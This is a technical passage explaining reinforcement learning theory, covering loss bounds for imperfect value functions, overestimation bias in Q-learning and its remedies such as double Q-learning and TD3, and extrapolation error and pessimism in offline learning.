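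Wrong predictions of the next state can do more damage, because the rest of the plan then starts from the wrong place. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) proves a bound that includes these errors. It also shows that as the plan gets longer, model error matters more and value error matters less. The paper mentions robots that push objects using a simple model in which nothing rolls or slides. Such a robot may keep overcorrecting until it pushes the object off the table.

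Their algorithm blends the model's predictions with learned values at every step of the plan, and relies more on the learned values as they improve. They tested it in simulation on balancing a pole on a cart, inserting a peg with a robot arm and turning a pen in a robot hand, giving the planner a deliberately wrong model for each task. They report that it performed about as well as planning with the correct model.

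### When every update adds an error

These bounds take the estimates as given. Value iteration, a common way to compute them, starts from arbitrary numbers and repeatedly replaces every estimate with its backup. If each round adds a new error of up to δ, *Contractive Models* shows that the estimates end up within δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal values and the greedy policy ends up losing at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the estimates may be off by as much as 1 and the policy may lose as much as 198.

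*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that this bound cannot be improved either. Its example is a chain of states in which the agent can move one state down for zero reward or stay and take a penalty, which is larger further up the chain. Staying is always a mistake, but small errors accumulate over iterations until they hide even the largest penalties.

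One remedy is to cycle through the last m policies, so that the agent doesn't repeat one policy's mistake forever. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proves that this multiplies the bound by (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵐ). With γ = 0.99 and m = 100, the bound is 63 times smaller.

With fitted functions, there may be no limit δ at all. *Contractive Models* gives an example with two states and no costs, where the optimal values are both zero. The fitted function always makes the estimate for state 2 twice the estimate for state 1, so it can represent the optimal values exactly. Both states lead to state 2. If the fit gives both states equal weight and γ is 0.99, each round still increases any nonzero estimates by 19%, without end. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning still has no global convergence guarantees outside problems small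 enough for a table. (Taking a maximum over noisy estimates adds a bias of its own, which the next section explains.)

### From the worst error to the average error

Even successful training controls only the average error over the data, not the largest error. If a million states are equally common in the data, one of them can have an error of 10,000 while the average absolute error is only 0.01. Scherrer (2018) therefore says that bounds based on the largest error are of limited use in practice (*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*).

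A bound based on average error has to account for how the new policy's choices differ from those in the data. Suppose the greedy policy makes each choice at most K times as often as it appears in the data. Then the average absolute error over the policy's choices is at most K times the average over the data. In the example with A, B and C, the greedy agent always took C, which made up 0.1% of the data, so K was 1,000. The average error over the data was 0.113, so the bound was 1,000 × 0.113 = 113, which is the error on C.

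K is a simple concentrability coefficient, a measure of coverage in which lower numbers are better. Rémi Munos introduced bounds of this kind in 2003 for algorithms that update their estimates repeatedly. In Scherrer's statement of them, the average loss is eventually at most

2γ K^(1/p)/(1 − γ)² × (the largest average error in any update).

Here p is 1 for mean absolute error and 2 for root-mean-square error. When p is 2, a coefficient of 10,000 makes the bound 100 times larger.

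The coefficient in these bounds is more demanding than the simple K, because nobody knows in advance which policies the algorithm will produce. For each number of steps i, let c(i) be the smallest number such that no sequence of i policies can make the agent more than c(i) times as likely to be in any state as the training distribution does. The coefficient is a weighted average of these numbers,

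K = (1 − γ)² × Σ (i + 1) γⁱ c(i), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

If some policy can reach a state that the training distribution never includes, K is infinite. In that case, a low average error provides no guarantee, however low it is. The loss is still finite, because no policy can lose more than the range of possible values.

More data does not always help. Scherrer gives an example in which the agent starts in one state and has infinitely many actions, each leading with certainty to a different state. No training distribution can give all of those states a probability above some fixed minimum, so K is infinite for every dataset. With N such actions, at least one destination makes up no more than 1/N of the data, so c(1), the coefficient for the first step, is at least N. Random outcomes can help because they limit how precisely a policy can steer toward a badly estimated state.

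Changing the algorithm can reduce the coverage needed from the training distribution. Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed in 2002, mixes only a small share of each new greedy policy into the current one and measures errors in the states that the current policy visits. Scherrer shows that the training distribution for this algorithm has to cover only the states that an optimal policy visits, which an expert may be able to describe. A suitable distribution always exists, even in his example with infinitely many actions.

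However, the conservative method can be slow. By Scherrer's limits, it could take up to about 713,000 rounds to reach an error of 1% of the largest possible value with γ = 0.99, compared with 461 for a method that switches fully to each new policy. The conservative method also needs fresh experience from each intermediate policy, so it does not solve the problem for an agent that must learn from a fixed dataset. Scherrer's own alternative, which builds a sequence of policies for successive steps, has both the weaker coverage requirement and the faster speed.

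### Small losses and failed tasks

A small loss does not show that a policy is safe or that it works. Singh and Yee warned that a policy that never reaches its goal can have almost the same discounted value as one that takes the best route. Suppose that the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 0.0066 at the start, so a policy that never arrives loses only 0.0066. Similarly, a disaster with a penalty of 1,000 that happens 1,000 steps from now reduces the value today by only 0.04.

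Singh and Yee recommend choosing rewards and discount factors carefully. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the best route to the goal worth 0.61, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses much more value, but the bound also becomes ten times larger for the same ε. To rule out such a policy, the state values must be accurate to about 0.00003 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.0003 when it is 0.999. The higher γ is the better choice here, though both requirements are severe.

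The bounds also measure loss by the recorded reward. If that reward is within δ of the right one everywhere, the value of any policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the best policy for the recorded reward loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) when measured by the right reward. This limit allows a large loss for the chess program that captures pieces but loses the game, because its reward is badly wrong in the positions that matter most.

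The action with the best average reward can also carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose one action usually gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving −1,000, while another always gives 0.5. The risky action is worth about 0.90 on average, so an agent that takes it has no regret as measured by average reward. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended the analysis of losses to tasks where actions are judged by their worst possible outcome. By that standard, the risky action is worth −1,000, and the agent should take the one that always gives 0.5.

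The proof of Singh and Yee's bound also works for such tasks. It relies on two properties of averages: adding ε to the value of every possible next state adds ε to the average, and raising some of the values never lowers the average. The minimum value over the possible next states has both properties, so the loss is again at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The same bound holds for some criteria between the average and the worst case. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves it for a criterion that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves it for a broad family of risk measures.

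But ε now refers to errors in estimates of the worst outcome, which are much harder to keep small. The disaster has a 90% chance of never happening in 1,000 trials of the risky action. If it doesn't happen, an agent that uses the worst outcome it has seen as its estimate would put the action's worst-case value at 1, an error of 1,001.

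## Overestimation bias: how taking the maximum corrupts learning

An agent that picks the action with the highest of several noisy value estimates gets, on average, less than it expected. In a single choice, it finds out about the shortfall when it acts. Q-learning, which underlies many reinforcement learning algorithms, takes the same kind of maximum in every update and uses the result to change other estimates before the agent has acted on it, so the overestimate spreads to them.

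### The Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then computes a target,

target = r + γ × (the highest estimate Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

and moves its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way toward it. The learning rate α sets how far. Updating one estimate from another in this way is known as bootstrapping. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, goes on trying every action in every state and lowers α at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the optimal values.

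Value estimates contain errors while they are being learned. Even if the noise in the estimates for the next state s′ averages zero, the maximum estimate is on average higher than the true value of the best action there, as long as another action's estimate is sometimes the highest. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much higher. Suppose s′ offers n equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −e and e. Measure each error by how far along that interval it lies, from 0 at −e to 1 at e. The chance that all n positions are below y is yⁿ, so the highest position averages n/(n + 1). Converting back to an error gives

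c = 2e × n/(n + 1) − e = e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The maximum is therefore too high by e/3 with two actions, 2e/3 with five, and nearly e with very many. The update discounts the maximum by γ, so the target is too high by γc.

The bias is largest when actions are equally good. If the best action leads the next by more than 2e, its estimate is always the highest and there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and near zero in games with few good moves. Rawat gives figures for the worn machine, where replacing it is worth 0.231 more than keeping it. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bias is only 0.00001. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.18, or 79% of the gap between the two actions.

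Taking the maximum can overestimate values even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose estimation errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C. They proved that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. With five actions and a mean square of 1, the bound is 0.5, reached when four estimates are 0.5 too high and one is 2 too low. They also fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states, using different samples for each of ten equally good actions. Even without noise, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the samples better but was further off between them, and the overestimation got worse.

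### How the inflation passes from state to state

An inflated target raises Q(s, a). If Q(s, a) then becomes the highest estimate in s, it raises the targets of the states that lead to s. Thrun and Schwartz analyzed this effect along a path whose only reward is 1, at the goal. If every update on the path includes the full bias c, each estimate is γ times the sum of the next estimate and c. Far from the goal, the estimates approach γc/(1 − γ), although the true values approach zero.

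With five actions and e = 0.05, c is 1/30. The table shows the resulting estimates for two discount factors.

| Steps before the final one | True value, γ = 0.95 | Estimate | True value, γ = 0.99 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 3.30 |

With γ = 0.95, the estimates are much too high but still increase toward the goal, so the agent can reach it. With γ = 0.99, they increase away from the goal, and a greedy agent that can choose between the two directions moves away from it. The order reverses when γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.968 here. Zero-mean errors would partly cancel along such a path, but taking the maximum gives them all the same sign, so they add up.

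A single inflated update can be enough to cause a mistake. Suppose the agent overestimates only the first value on a path of L steps and has learned every later value correctly. The first two values should differ by γᴸ⁻¹(1 − γ), so their order is wrong if the overestimate, γc, is larger than this. The difference is small at both low and high discount factors, because a low one makes all distant values tiny and a high one makes neighboring values almost equal. With five actions and L = 60, no discount factor keeps the order right unless e is below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward at the goal. With e = 0.05, γ must be between 0.80 and 0.95 for paths of 10 steps, and no value works for paths longer than 12 steps.

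These limits show when the average estimates are in the wrong order under worst-case assumptions, but they do not prove that every run fails. Thrun and Schwartz therefore tested a simulated robot with five actions that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. They trained it with six kinds of function approximator. The best one stored past examples and interpolated between them, but even then learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Two other kinds never did better than chance. In a weak variant with a linear output layer, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no policy could earn more than 1.

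The failures fit the theory, but the experiment had no version without the maximum for comparison. Fitted values can also grow without limit for other reasons, as in the earlier example with two states and no costs. Thrun and Schwartz suggested several remedies, including relying more on observed rewards and less on estimates, and training the approximator to predict low values where examples are sparse. (The second idea returned decades later in methods for learning from a fixed dataset.)

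### How long overestimates last

Large overestimates can occur even without function approximation. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette, using a table with one state. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which yields $0 and is optimal. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning estimated that every bet was worth between $22.63 and $22.67.

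If a bet on a single number wins early, its estimate can jump to about $35. Since every bet leads back to the same table, the targets of all the other bets then include 95% of that amount. The learning rate was 1/n, where n is the number of trials, so each trial multiplies an error shared by all the bets by 1 − 0.05/n. The error therefore falls in proportion to n^−0.05, and halving it takes about a million times as many trials. A learning rate that declined more slowly helped, but after 100,000 trials the agent's estimate for each bet was still about $9.60.

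Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, give a lower bound on the bias in a simple case. The agent chooses a side, and that side then offers k actions whose rewards are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. After N trials of each action, the value of choosing that side is too high, on average, by at least

0.68 × γσ √(ln k / N).

With ten actions, σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.10 after 100 trials of each action and 0.01 after 10,000. The bound grows with the noise and, slowly, with the number of actions.

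Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, studies positive and negative errors separately. The maximum is never lower than the estimate for an optimal action, so a single optimal policy is enough to bound the negative errors. But any overestimated action can supply the maximum, so the bound on positive errors has to allow for every policy. The guaranteed rate of decay is therefore never faster for positive errors than for negative ones, and can be slower.

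In Lee's example, an agent has two actions that earn nothing and lead back to the same state, so both are worth zero. It updates the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. The first estimate starts at −20 and the second at +1. If each step applies the average update, the underestimate of 20 is gone after 69 steps, while the overestimate of 1 has shrunk by only 3%. Both updates use 0.9 times the higher estimate as their target, so the low estimate rises quickly, while the high estimate falls slowly because its target is only 10% below its current value.

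Part of this contrast exists because the agent rarely updates the overestimated action. If it overestimated the frequently updated action instead, the two errors would decay at nearly the same rate. Lee also notes that the theorem compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that positive errors always last longer or that the estimates are too high on average.

### Double Q-learning and underestimation

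Van Hasselt's remedy uses one set of estimates to choose the best action in the next state and another to value it. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and repeats these steps:

1. In state s, it takes an action, usually the one with the highest average of the two estimates, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It picks one of the tables at random. Suppose it picks A.
3. It finds the action in s′ with the highest estimate in A.
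4. It looks up that action's estimate in B, multiplies it by γ and adds r. This is the target.
5. It moves A's estimate for the original action toward the target.

If the agent picks B in step 2, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so when lucky rewards make an action look good in A, its value in B is usually not inflated in the same way. In roulette, the estimates came close to the true values much faster than with Q-learning. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge on the optimal values under standard conditions much like those for Q-learning.

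If the estimates are independent, B's value for the action A chose is correct on average. But A does not always choose the best action, so B's value underestimates the best action's value on average. The average underestimate equals the average regret of A's choice. It is zero when all actions are equally good, which is the case where ordinary Q-learning overestimates most.

In other cases, the remedy can cause a larger bias than it removes. If the true values in the earlier example of two options one unit apart are 0 and 1, the higher of the two full-sample estimates averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. Choosing an option with half of the data and estimating its value with the other half gives an average of 0.69, which is 0.31 too low.

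Van Hasselt also tested both algorithms in a small grid world where each step before the goal gave a random reward of −12 or +10. Double Q-learning received much more reward per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer to the true value of 0.36.

Döring and colleagues point out that Q-learning and double Q-learning can both fail in the same problem. If the worse of two sides has noisier rewards or more actions, Q-learning may overestimate it enough to prefer it, while double Q-learning's underestimation may make an agent pass over the better side. Their algorithm estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, not just the average. It behaves more like double Q-learning where an action's estimated variance is high compared with the other actions', and more like ordinary Q-learning elsewhere.

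### Measurements in Atari games

In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. It combines Q-learning with a neural network and computes its targets with an older copy of that network, so the targets don't shift at every update. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns its trained policies earned. DQN overestimated the returns in all 49 games they tested, by varying amounts, even though the games were deterministic.

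The remedy, Double DQN, changes only the target. The current network chooses the next action, and the older copy values it. The first test kept all the settings that had been tuned for DQN. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix and from 17% to 397% in Double Dunk. But raw scores were lower in 18 of the 49 games, and in Centipede the normalized score fell from 63% to 21%.

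The clearest evidence of harm came from Asterix and Wizard of Wor. DQN's value estimates in these games grew so large that they were plotted on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates rose. Fitted values can also become unstable without maximization bias, but Double DQN used the same kind of network and training and was much more stable. This comparison, which the 1993 robot experiment lacked, suggests that the maximum caused much of the damage.

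### Policies trained on a value estimate

In robot control, an action is often a set of continuous forces, so the agent can't compare every option. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy, the actor, to choose actions that get high estimates from a learned value function, the critic. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that overestimation bias remains even though the update contains no explicit maximum.

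Their proof resembles the one for the optimizer's curse. It compares a small policy update that follows the critic with one that follows the true values. The first policy's estimated value is at least as high as the second's, but its true value is no higher. So if the critic does not underestimate the second policy on average, it overestimates the first. They measured clear overestimation in two simulated walking tasks by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes.

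Double DQN's remedy did little here, because the policy changes so slowly that the current network and its older copy are nearly the same. Training two separate actors and critics worked better but still left some overestimation, since both critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. TD3 therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in every target. It also updates the policy less often and adds some smoothing of the values. It beat the leading methods of the time on all seven simulated control tasks tested.

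Taking the lower estimate creates a bias toward underestimation. If both critics are right on average and have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate averages 0.56 below the action's true value. With a standard deviation of 4, it averages 2.26 below. The method thus penalizes actions on which the critics tend to disagree. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this an advantage because it favors states with reliable estimates. The method does not help if both critics make the same mistake.

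They also argue that underestimation does far less harm than overestimation, because the policy avoids actions that look bad and so does not spread their errors. But an agent that avoids an action gets no new evidence about it, so it may never learn that the action is good. Rawat mentions a 2019 finding by Ciosek and colleagues that this method can be too pessimistic when uncertainty is high.

### When overestimation is harmless or useful

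Overestimating every action's value by the same amount should do no harm, because it doesn't change which action ranks highest. Van Hasselt et al. and Döring et al. both accept this. DQN, for example, played Pong optimally even though it slightly overestimated its values.

But the bias is rarely uniform. It depends on how noisy the estimates are, how many actions are available in a state and how close those actions are in value. Even when every update adds the same amount of bias, the total varies between states, because a state far from the goal accumulates the inflation of all the states after it. The inflation is largest where several actions are equally good. The choice between those actions doesn't matter, so the harm comes earlier, when the agent uses the state's inflated value to decide whether to go there.

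Overestimation bias can grow as an agent gains experience. This weakens a second defense of the bias, which is that it encourages exploration. Many algorithms explore through "optimism in the face of uncertainty", deliberately giving a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. If such an action turns out to be bad, new evidence lowers its estimate. In roulette, however, the initial estimate of $0 was already slightly optimistic for every bet, and after 100,000 trials of each bet the estimates were many dollars higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues add that the bias appears only after updates, so it can make an agent overconfident about actions it seems to know well.

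Some early overestimation may still help. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of update in a small problem with noise added to the values. Updates that used the maximum raised the estimates quickly but left them too high, while updates that used the average value of the current policy's actions were slower and had little bias. The paper's method therefore starts close to the maximum and gradually moves to the average. On ten simulated locomotion tasks, this raised the average score of TD3 from 493 to 740 and that of SAC, another common algorithm, from 658 to 746.

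They suggest that early overestimation makes the agent try more actions and correct their values. Their results don't show how much of the gain came from this, since the maximum also speeds up learning directly by letting the estimates approach the optimal values before the policy has improved. Correction by trial is a poor safeguard against unsafe actions, because the agent must take the overestimated action to correct its value. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot make this correction at all.

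### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Double DQN reduced the bias, but *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that it still overestimated in tests on 57 Atari games. The paper also compared it with two versions closer to the original double Q-learning, in which two learned value functions supply each other's targets. One version used a single network with two outputs, and its overestimation was slightly but consistently lower than Double DQN's. The other used two separate networks and mostly underestimated.

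Both versions outscored Double DQN overall. The version with two outputs had the higher median score, although the version with separate networks overestimated less. So reducing the bias helped, but the algorithm that overestimated least was not clearly the best. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of bias, because the new versions act on the average of two value functions and update each one half as often.

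*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports a more direct test in simulated control. Its algorithm predicts a distribution of returns and discards the largest values before computing each target. Performance fell substantially when the algorithm kept those values.

The bias can grow with the number of actions. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 20 and 80 actions, all with a mean reward of zero and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimate was above zero and double Q-learning's was below zero, and both errors were larger when there were more actions. Van Hasselt's analysis predicts no underestimation when actions are equally good and samples are independent, but these agents chose actions partly by their own estimates and may have seldom returned to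 those that had been unlucky early on.

One proposed compromise uses one table to shortlist the K actions with the highest estimates, then takes the other table's highest estimate among those actions. A shortlist of one gives double Q-learning, while a shortlist of all the actions brings back the upward bias. Increasing K therefore moves the bias from negative to positive, but the best K depends on the problem.

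Teams of agents face the largest action sets, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the logarithmic bound on the largest normal error to such teams, which gives a maximum bias of 4.8 standard deviations in this example. If the noise in each joint estimate stays the same, the bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. But some methods calculate the joint value by adding up a separate estimate for each agent. Each agent's maximum is then inflated separately, so the total bias grows in proportion to the number of agents.

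Their method replaces the single highest joint estimate with a weighted average. The average includes the joint actions in which at most one agent departs from its greedy choice, and gives more weight to those with similar effects. Adding the method to several existing algorithms reduced overestimation and improved results on standard multi-agent tests, including battles in the video game StarCraft.

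## Actions the data do not cover, and pessimism as a response

Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records, without letting it try actions itself. This suits fields where experiments are expensive or risky. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) mentions medicine, which has large archives of health records, and self-driving cars, which can learn from recordings of human drivers. But the people or programs that produced the records left many actions untried, and a greedy agent ranks those actions by estimates that no data support.

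### How extrapolation error arises

A neural network estimates the value of untried actions by generalizing from recorded ones. Suppose a robot can push an object with a force between 0 and 10. The records contain only forces up to 3, and over that range the value of a push equals its force. A straight line fits the records perfectly and predicts a value of 10 for a force of 10. If pushes above 5 break the object and are worth −20, the greedy agent chooses a force of 10 and overestimates its value by 30, although its estimates have no error on the data. If the line had sloped downward, its estimates for strong pushes would have been just as unfounded, but the agent would never have acted on them because they would have been low.

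*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the error that enters a value estimate when the agent's policy takes actions that are rare or missing in the data. In Q-learning, this error also spreads to the values of recorded actions, because their targets may include the estimated value of a next action that is missing from the data.

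As a result, the value estimates can grow without limit. Suppose a recorded action earns 1 and leads back to the same state, so that repeating it forever is worth 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the network always rates some untried action 10% higher, each round of updates sets the recorded action's estimate to 1 plus 0.99 × 1.1 times its previous value. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 100 after 27 rounds and reaches about 57,000 after 100 rounds.

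Fujimoto and colleagues add two related causes, which are sampling noise in the recorded outcomes and training that gives most weight to the most common actions. Giving more weight to the actions the new policy prefers helps only if the data contain those actions.

### Learning from another agent's data

To measure the effect, they used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. One agent acted and produced the data, while a second learned from those data without ever acting. Both used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm. The experiment had three versions:

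- **Final buffer.** The acting agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions. The passive agent then learned from everything the acting agent had recorded.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time on the same growing set of records, but only one of them acted.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behavior, and the passive agent learned from those.

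The passive agent did much worse than the acting agent in all three versions, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. Neither the varied data of the final buffer nor the expert data prevented this. In the imitation version, the passive agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, because it overrated them, and it failed to learn the task. An expert's records contain few mistakes, so they give little evidence that other actions are bad.

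The concurrent version is the most informative. The two agents had the same algorithm and data, yet a large gap appeared in every trial, and only the passive agent's estimates diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the agents' initial policies. The two networks probably overrated different actions. The acting agent tried the ones it overrated, and the resulting data corrected its estimates. Those data contained little information about the actions the passive agent overrated.

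Ordinary algorithms can succeed offline if the data are large and varied enough. Agarwal and colleagues (2019) found that algorithms trained on the whole 50-million-step training history of an Atari-playing agent did about as well as an agent that played the games itself. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) then used less favorable data: 10 million steps from a single, partly trained DQN agent, which made 20% of its moves at random in most episodes and almost none in the rest. Many of the algorithms did worse than the agent that produced the data.

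### Correction by trying, and its limits

An agent that learns from the results of its actions can correct an overestimate by trying the action. In the earlier example, action A was worth 10, B was worth 12, and C was worth −100 but had an estimate of 13. Suppose that estimate came from a single lucky record, and the next trial of C gives −100. The average of the two records is −43.5, so the agent switches to B after losing 112 once, compared with choosing B from the start. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset never updates its estimate, so it takes C every time and loses 112,000 over a thousand choices.

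Retraining the offline agent on the same records does not correct its estimates for actions those records don't cover, however long the training lasts. People can correct the estimates by deploying the agent, recording what happens and retraining it on the new records, but only after the agent has acted on the wrong estimates.

Trying an action is no remedy if the first mistake is irreversible. Suppose the agent chooses again at every step and γ is 0.99, so that always taking B is worth 1,200. Trying C once and then returning to B lowers the return by 112. If C also destroys the robot, trying it lowers the return by 1,300, because the agent loses all its later rewards. The trial still shows what C is worth, but the agent has no later choices in which to use that knowledge.

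### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimism avoids such mistakes without any trials. The agent subtracts from each estimate an allowance for how wrong it might be, and takes the action with the highest result. As before, v(a) is the true value of action a, u(a) is its estimate and b is the best action. Let w(a) be the allowance, and let p be the action with the highest u(a) − w(a). If no error is larger than its allowance in either direction, then

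v(p) ≥ u(p) − w(p) ≥ u(b) − w(b) ≥ v(b) − 2w(b).

The first step holds because the estimate for p is at most w(p) too high, the second because p has the highest score, and the third because the estimate for b is at most w(b) too low. So

regret = v(b) − v(p) ≤ 2w(b).

This bound includes only the allowance for the best action, so the other estimates can be wrong by any amount, provided that their allowances are at least as large as their errors. But for the greedy choice g, the regret is at most w(g) + w(b), and w(g) can be very large.

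Suppose the data contain 1,000 records of A, B and C, and the allowance is 120 divided by the square root of the number of records.

| Action | True value | Estimate | Records | Allowance | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 500 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 499 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| C | −100 | 13 | 1 | 120 | −107 |

The agent takes B and has no regret, and the bound guarantees a regret of at most 10.7. The agent would still take B if the estimate for C rose to 1,000, provided that C's allowance rose to match the larger error.

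The first step of the proof also provides a safety check. It shows that the chosen action is worth at least its score, so the action is safe if its score is above the floor that defines an unsafe action. If no action scores above the floor, the agent can stop and ask for help. Shrinking the estimates toward a prior gives no such guarantee. It still ranked C above a safe action worth 4, whereas a pessimistic agent takes the safe action if that action is well measured.

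Pessimism also makes the agent pass up good actions that have little evidence behind them. If C were really worth 200 and had an estimate of 100, its score would be −20. The agent would take B and lose 188, which is within the bound of 240. The proof also works if any other action replaces b, so pessimism guarantees a result close to that of the best well-measured action, even when the data contain almost no information about the best action overall.

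All of this depends on the allowances. If the error on the chosen action exceeds its allowance, the bound becomes

regret ≤ 2w(b) + [e(p) − w(p)],

where e(p) is that error. With an allowance of 5 instead of 120, C would have a score of 8, and the agent would take it. One allowance that is far too small can therefore be enough to bring the original problem back.

### Pessimism over many steps

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. For each state and action, it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts an allowance for error, and limits the result to the range of possible values. In each state, it then chooses the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when it computes the previous step.

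Their analysis splits regret into three parts. The first is the sum of the overestimates along the learned policy's path. They call it spurious correlation because the same data determine both the errors and the path. It is the optimizer's curse spread over many steps. The second, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, is the sum of the underestimates along the optimal policy's path. The third comes from imperfect optimization and is never positive for a greedy policy. This split extends the earlier bound on regret, e(g) − e(b), from single actions to whole paths.

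If the allowances are large enough everywhere, subtracting them leaves no overestimates, so spurious correlation adds nothing to the regret. The regret is then at most twice the expected sum of the allowances along the optimal policy's path. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted version, in which an allowance t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. If every allowance on the optimal path is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the regret is at most 2, even if estimates elsewhere are off by thousands.

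Earlier guarantees needed data that covered every policy the algorithm might produce, and concentrability coefficients measure that coverage. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the optimal policy's path, and nobody has to know that path in advance. If they do, the regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues prove this for the case where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in that setting, so intrinsic uncertainty is a limit set by the data.

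When the values are in a table, the allowance subtracted from the estimate for an action with N records is a constant divided by √(N + 1). Exploring agents often add a bonus of similar size instead. This difference makes sense because an exploring agent learns from a bad choice and an offline agent does not.

*Performance guarantees for model-based Approximate Dynamic Programming in continuous spaces* (Beuchat, Georghiou and Lygeros, 2016) proves that when value estimates err only on the optimistic side, a greedy controller loses at most 1/(1 − γ) times their average error in the states it visits. The regret inequality gives a similar bound for a single choice. If no estimate is too low, regret is at most e(g), the error on the chosen action. With pessimistic estimates, which are never too high, regret is at most the underestimate of the best action. Optimism therefore works if the estimates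 are accurate where the agent goes, and acting provides data there. Pessimism works if they are accurate where the best policy goes, and for an offline agent that depends on who collected the data.

### How algorithms set the allowance

The theory doesn't provide a valid allowance for a neural network. *False Correlation Reduction* describes the remaining problem as finding an allowance that is both valid and small. Practical methods use substitutes.

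Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed batch-constrained Q-learning in the same paper as the Hopper experiments. The method in effect sets the allowance to zero for actions that resemble the data and to infinity for all others. A model trained on the records generates several actions that are likely in the current state. A second network can adjust each of them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The agent just imitates the data if the model generates only one action and the second network leaves it unchanged, but it becomes an ordinary greedy agent if the number of actions and the size of the adjustments are unlimited.

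In a deterministic problem with a table of values, one record shows exactly what an action does. Batch-constrained learning finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data, provided the records form complete sequences. The guarantee does not extend to problems with random outcomes, where a single record may not reflect an action's typical result.

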